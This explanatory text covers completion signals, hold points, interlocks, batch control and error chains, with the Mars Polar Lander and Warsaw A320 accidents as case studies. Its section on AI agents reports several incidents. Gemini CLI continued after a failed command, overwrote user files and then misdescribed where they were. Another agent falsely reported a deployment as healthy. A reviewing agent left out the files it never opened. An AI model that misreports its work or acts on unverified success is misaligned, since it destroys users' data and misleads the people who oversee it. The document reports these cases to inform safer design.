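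Operators who review a task at the end can also be given too much to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. A full record is a poor way to discover faults, though it is useful for tracing a known one.

Milestones also let the operator know in advance when to pay attention, an advantage the calculation leaves out. Mumaw and Billman cite research by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots' minds often wander while they monitor a flight, but that pilots may be able to suppress this when they expect a short and important period. A two-minute check at a hold point is such a period, unlike two hours of watching a display.

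### Comparing delay and attention

The four approaches can be compared on a two-hour task that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the operator recognises a failure whenever they check.

| Feedback | How the operator uses it | Average delay in noticing a failure | Attention used if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | A 5-second glance every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2 minutes, in 24 glances |
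| Milestones | A 2-minute check every half hour | 15 minutes | 8 minutes, in 4 checks |
| Exceptions | An alarm catches 80% of failures after 1 minute, and a 5-minute check at the end finds the rest | About 13 minutes | 5 minutes, plus any false alarms |
| Final report | A 5-minute check at the end | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |

The continuous display's apparent advantage depends on the operator glancing at it throughout the two hours. If the operator stops after the first half hour and returns only at the end, the average delay rises from 2.5 minutes to about 34. Each of the 24 glances also interrupts other work and is likely to take longer than five seconds, since participants in the Sidekick study spent about 9 to 13 seconds on each visit. A continuous display suits people who are already watching the process, such as drivers and control-room staff.

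With exceptions, the delay before an operator learns of a failure varies widely around the average. Operators learn of four in five failures after a minute, but the rest take an hour on average and might go unnoticed indefinitely without the check at the end. Exceptions are therefore a good way to shorten the delay for faults that designers can foresee, but they don't replace a test of the outcome.

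How much a delay in feedback matters depends on what happens in the meantime. In the leaking tank transfer, the pipe loses 3 cubic metres an hour, so a 15-minute delay lets less than one cubic metre leak. If an AI agent has misnamed some files, waiting for the final report does little further harm, because the operator can rename them. But if the agent is about to send a confidential document to the wrong person, even a one-minute delay is too long. The operator needs a hold point before the document goes out, as in the OpenClaw user's rule about sending.

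## How a completion signal starts the next task

A completion signal often triggers the next step as well as informing the operator. A washing machine unlocks its door after the last spin. When the tank controller reports that it has filled tank B, a heater may switch on. The heater starts whether or not anyone has read the message, so a false signal can cause damage before an operator can question it.

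### Permissives, interlocks and hold points

LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* uses a large furnace to illustrate permissives, the conditions that must be met before a step can start. The control system can light the burners only after switches confirm that the fuel pressure is neither too high nor too low, the fan is moving air, the damper in the exhaust stack is in position and the access door is shut.

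The end of an earlier task can also be a permissive. Furnaces usually blow fresh air through the chamber before ignition to clear leftover gas, and the burners cannot light until they receive a "purge complete" signal. If a timer that starts with the fan motor sends that signal, a broken fan belt could let the burners light in a chamber full of gas. A timer that counts only while a sensor detects moving air would not send the signal if the belt broke.

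A permissive normally applies only at startup. The trade website Automation Forum gives the example of a pump that cannot start until its suction valve is open. If the valve closes ten minutes later, the permissive does not stop the pump. That requires an interlock, which stays active while the equipment runs.

OPC Foundation's *Interlocks*, in a specification for subsea equipment, uses the words differently. It defines an interlock as a type of permissive that prevents or warns against an unwanted command, and it allows some operators to override the interlock. An operator therefore can't tell from the name "interlock" whether the device will stop a running pump, block a command, or only warn about it.

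A hold point leaves the decision to a person. The three arrangements would work like this for the heater in tank B, which needs at least 48 cubic metres of liquid to cover it:

| Arrangement | What happens | What lets the heater run |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | The heater cannot start with less than 48 cubic metres | The level reaches 48 |
| Interlock | The heater cuts out if the level falls below 48 while it is on | The level recovers, often followed by a manual reset |
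| Hold point | The controller stops before heating and waits | The operator authorises it |

A designer can use all three together. The permissive would catch a short transfer, the interlock would catch a leak that began later, and an operator at the hold point might notice a problem that neither measures, such as the wrong liquid in the tank.

### Batch control

Factories that make medicines, paint or food in batches have to manage many of these handovers. Their main standard is ISA-88, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Its first part (ISA, 2010) separates the recipe for a product from the control of the equipment that makes it. The recipe divides the work into small units called phases, such as "transfer 40 cubic metres" or "heat to 60 degrees". The reference model for the states a phase can be in is in an informative annex, so suppliers can vary it.

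The software company Sepasoft uses a version in which a batch engine follows the recipe and issues commands. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs the equipment, reports the equipment's state.

| Command from the batch engine | State while the equipment responds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | Complete |
| Pause | Pausing | Paused |
| Hold | Holding | Held |
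| Restart, after a hold | Restarting | Running |
| Stop | Stopping | Stopped |
| Abort | Aborting | Aborted |
| Reset | Resetting | Idle |

A phase reports "holding" when it acknowledges a hold command and "held" once the hold has taken effect. Pumps take time to run down and valves take time to close, so a technician who wants to open a pipe should wait for "held". The batch engine can order a phase to start or stop, but it has no command for "complete". Only the equipment's controller can report that the phase has finished, using whatever test its programmer wrote.

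The recipe has a set of conditions, called a transition, for moving from one phase to the next, and "complete" does not have to be the only one. ISA's *Automating procedures in the continuous process* describes the same method for plants that run without a break, and lists the current state, performance measurements and an operator's acknowledgement among the possible conditions. For the tank, a designer could require both "transfer complete" and a level in tank B within the tolerance.

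In automatic mode, the sequence advances as soon as the conditions for the next transition hold. Rockwell Automation's *Perform semi-auto processing*, an instruction page for its batch software, explains that in semi-automatic mode the active step finishes its work, the sequence pauses when the next transition becomes true, and the operator clicks "Resume" to continue. *Perform semi-auto phase processing*, also from Rockwell, describes how a phase can pause partway through, at break points that a programmer has placed inside it.

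Waiting for the operator at each transition makes the batch take longer. A recipe with five phases has four transitions, so an operator who takes 15 minutes to respond to each adds an hour. But waiting also gives the operator a chance to catch a false completion before the next phase starts, provided the display shows the information the NRC says operators should have before they authorise the next step.

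A sensible compromise is to let the sequence advance automatically through steps that are easy to reverse and hold it before steps that are not, such as adding an expensive ingredient. If a hold is essential, the designer should make the transition require the operator's acknowledgement, because a hold that exists only in semi-automatic mode disappears when somebody switches the batch back to automatic to save time.

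### Mars Polar Lander: a signal that came too early

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, investigated the loss. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) says the probable cause was an early shutdown of the descent engines. The board had no data from the descent and could not rule out other failures, but it had little doubt about this one.

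Touchdown was the completion signal that triggered the next task, cutting the engines. The lander had to do this within 50 milliseconds of the first leg reaching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the software read every 10 milliseconds. Two positive readings in a row from any one leg counted as a touchdown.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could set off the sensors. In many tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did.

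Engineers knew about these false signals, so the system requirements prohibited use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later raised to 40. But this restriction was missing from the software specification. The designers had the software start reading the sensors before entry, to keep the load on the processor steady, and it stored any touchdown it detected.

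| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored record | Effect on the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Touchdown, briefly | Touchdown | None, because the software may not act yet |
| Next 63 seconds | No contact | Touchdown | None |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact | Touchdown | The software shuts them down |

At 40 metres the software also tested for broken sensors by rejecting any that already showed contact. The jolt was over by then, so the sensors passed. All three conditions for cutting the engines were now met: a sensor had passed the test, the software was permitted to act, and a touchdown was on record. JPL calculated that the lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. NASA's *Entry, Descent And Landing* says the lander was meant to descend the last few metres at a constant speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

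The 40-metre permissive worked, but it limited only when the software could act on the record, not how old the record could be. Engineers on the next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the record before each new reading. The same precaution applies to the tank, because a heater that starts on an old "transfer complete" signal may start after the tank has drained. Requiring a current level of 48 cubic metres prevents this.

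JPL's engineers and their contractor, Lockheed Martin, had several chances to find the error. A test in June 1997 revealed the false signals two weeks before a review of the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running and saw nothing unusual, because the sensors were miswired. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not repeat the unfolding, which the procedure was meant to test. The fault was found only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out later.

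### Lufthansa 2904: a signal that came too late

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

In this case the completion signal was that the aircraft had landed. Two braking systems depended on this signal: the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed fully in the air, so the aircraft's computers blocked both until they detected signs of a landing. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorber of each main landing gear carried a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The spoilers could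 deploy under the same condition, or when wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override these conditions.

Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the bump made the crew think, wrongly, that both sides were down. The pilot pressed the wheel brakes, which did not respond, and asked the other pilot to help. The left gear registered contact 9 seconds later and 755 metres further on, and the spoilers and reversers deployed only then. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about another four seconds to respond.

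The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. The recorded speeds suggest that, without the delay in braking, it might just have stopped on the runway. If it had slowed from first contact at the average rate recorded after the second, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. This rough estimate is optimistic because the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight at first contact, which would have made the brakes less effective.

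The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw mainly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the logic. These included landing with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have abandoned the approach. The commission added that the design had restricted the crew's use of the brakes, and it recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. The signal was correct throughout by the computers' definition, because the left gear had not yet taken the weight. It was the crew who wrongly believed the touchdown was complete. But the aircraft was running out of runway in the meantime, and a system that requires certainty before starting the next task can start it too late.

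### Choosing between early and late

Mars Polar Lander treated a signal from any one of its three legs as a touchdown, while the A320's reversers required signals from both main gears. To compare such rules, suppose that each of three sensors has a 1% chance of reporting an event that has not happened and a 1% chance of missing one that has, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for starting the next task | Starts when it should not | Fails to start when it should |
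|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 3% | 0.0001% |
| At least two sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three sensors | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of the lander's three leg sensors to agree would not have reliably prevented a false shutdown, because the sensors were not independent and the same jolt shook every leg. JPL unfolded the next lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber. One leg gave a false signal long enough to shut down the engines the first time, and two legs did the second time. A two-sensor rule would have prevented only the first shutdown. In a real landing, it would also have kept the engines running until a second leg reached the ground, when the lander might already be tipping.

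Waiting for a longer signal has a similar drawback. If the software had required five positive readings in a row instead of two, it would have ignored any false signal shorter than 40 milliseconds. But confirming a real touchdown could then have taken all 50 milliseconds available, leaving no time to stop the engines. The extra line of code was a much better fix because it made early shutdowns less likely without adding any delay.

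When better evidence is not available, the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *P* be the probability that the earlier task is complete. Starting early does harm only if the task is not complete, and waiting wastes something only if it is. It is therefore better to start when:

*P* × cost of waiting > (1 − *P*) × cost of starting too early

If an early start does 9 times as much harm as a wait, *P* has to be above 90% to justify starting, and if it does 99 times as much, above 99%. In the earlier example, *P* was 93.7% after a "done" signal alone and 99.3% after the signal and an independent check, so the signal alone would justify starting in the first case but not the second.

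The hardest cases are those where both mistakes are disastrous, as they were for the lander and the airliner. An override lets a crew act if the automation waits too long, but it also passes the decision to people who may be wrong. The pilots at Warsaw would probably have used one at first contact, mistakenly believing that both gears were on the runway.

### How errors build up along a chain

When each task starts the next, small error rates add up. Suppose a sequence has five steps, and each begins on a signal that is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five signals are right is:

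0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the runs therefore contain at least one step that should not have started.

| Each signal is right | All right over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

The errors may not be independent. If all five signals come from one gauge, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that a run is sound could be as high as 95%. That is better on average, but in that case the later signals can't expose an early mistake.

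A single false signal can spoil every step after it, even if those steps are carried out correctly. Suppose the transfer to tank B is the first phase of a recipe. The second adds 250 kilograms of an ingredient, 5 kilograms for each of the expected 50 cubic metres. The third heats the mixture, the fourth stirs it and the fifth pumps it into containers. If the tank contains only 44 cubic metres, the mixture is about 14% too strong. The later signals are all true, since 250 kilograms went in, the mixture reached its temperature and the stirrer ran. An operator who compares each of these later phases with its own instruction will find nothing wrong.

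If signals are 95% reliable, a run of five steps has an average of 0.25 false signals. If every false signal also spoils the steps that follow, an average of 0.7 steps need redoing, almost three times as many.

The operator can improve the odds by checking the work partway through. The next table assumes that the check catches 90% of any errors made so far and that the operator repairs those it catches.

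| When the operator checks | Chance that the finished run is sound |
|---|---|
| Never | 77% |
| After step 1 | 81% |
| After step 3 | 89% |
| After step 4 | 93% |
| After step 5 | 98%, if repair is still possible |

The best place for a single hold point is just before the first step that nobody can undo. A check there covers as many steps as possible while the operator can still correct a fault. In this recipe, that step is the packing. The operator can correct the strength by adding the missing 6 cubic metres before then, but not after the fifth phase, when the product is already in its containers.

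### AI agents that build on earlier steps

An AI agent's task is also a chain of steps, and the agent usually decides whether each step has succeeded before it begins the next. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the command had succeeded.

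The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* reports that the moves then overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because a computer may treat a move to a folder that does not exist as an instruction to rename the file. The first file takes the missing folder's name, and each later file takes the same name and replaces the one before it. Each move can still look successful on its own.

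The evidence comes from one user and from the agent's own messages. Gupta posted the story as anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In the passage that readers quoted, the agent wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. It also wrote that the files were in an unknown location, which was wrong if the moves had overwritten them, so its account of the failure needed checking too.

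Checking that the new folder existed would have stopped the sequence before the first move. The agent could also have copied the files, compared the copies with the originals, and only then deleted the originals. That takes longer and uses more disk space, but it puts the irreversible step last.

Later reports of agents destroying files do not all have the same cause. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the company's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive. The agent's message gives "a code error" as the cause, which doesn't establish that the agent mistook a failed step for a finished one. A closer parallel is in Yang and colleagues' study, where an agent reported "deployed and healthy" while the old version of the service was still running. If that message had prompted another agent to delete data that only the old version used, the live service could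 have failed.

When one agent passes work to another, the second often receives only a report. Suppose the agent reviewing the payment program reports two flaws but omits the six files it never opened. A second agent fixes the two flaws, and a third releases the program. Both do their own work correctly, and neither has any sign that files went unreviewed. Smyth and colleagues' results with subagents suggest that this risk exists in practice, although they did not measure how often another agent acted on a misleading report.

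A permissive would help here too. Before starting, each agent could test the condition its own step depends on instead of accepting the previous agent's "done". For example, the agent that releases the program could require a log entry for each of the 20 files, which would catch the unread files but not a misread one.

### What people forget after "done"

A completion signal also prompts the operator to stop paying attention to the task and turn to something else. People tend to forget any step that remains at this point, which psychologists call a post-completion error. Common examples are leaving the original on the glass of a photocopier and driving away from a petrol station without the fuel cap.

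Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, use the example of leaving a bank card in a cash machine. The customer's goal is to get cash, so the task feels finished once the money arrives, although the card is still in the slot. People who do this know they need their card and remember it on most visits. Byrne and Bovair proposed that whether they remember depends on how much else they are holding in mind. They built a computer model of working memory, the small store that keeps information active during a task. In the model, a heavy load made forgetting the last step more likely once the main goal was reached, and laboratory experiments produced the error under similar conditions.

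Interruptions appear to make matters worse. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a later simulation that reproduced both Byrne and Bovair's memory effect and a 30% effect of interruptions that other researchers had found in a simulated stock-trading task. The simulation offers only modest support for the theory because it was built to explain known results. But the finding about interruptions is relevant to delegated work, because an operator waiting for a signal is usually doing something else when it arrives.

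Banks largely solved the problem by changing the steps so that customers didn't need better memories. Many machines return the card before releasing the cash, so customers have to take the card to get their money. Others have customers swipe the card while holding on to it, so they never have to retrieve it.

Designers can do the same for delegated tasks. If an operator has to close a hand valve after every transfer, the controller can withhold "transfer complete" until a sensor detects that the valve is shut. This is harder when an AI coding agent needs temporary access to a customer database, because the operator cannot withdraw the access until the work is over, and by then the operator has read "done" and moved on. The access could instead expire after a few hours, or the system could block the agent's next task until the operator withdraws the access.
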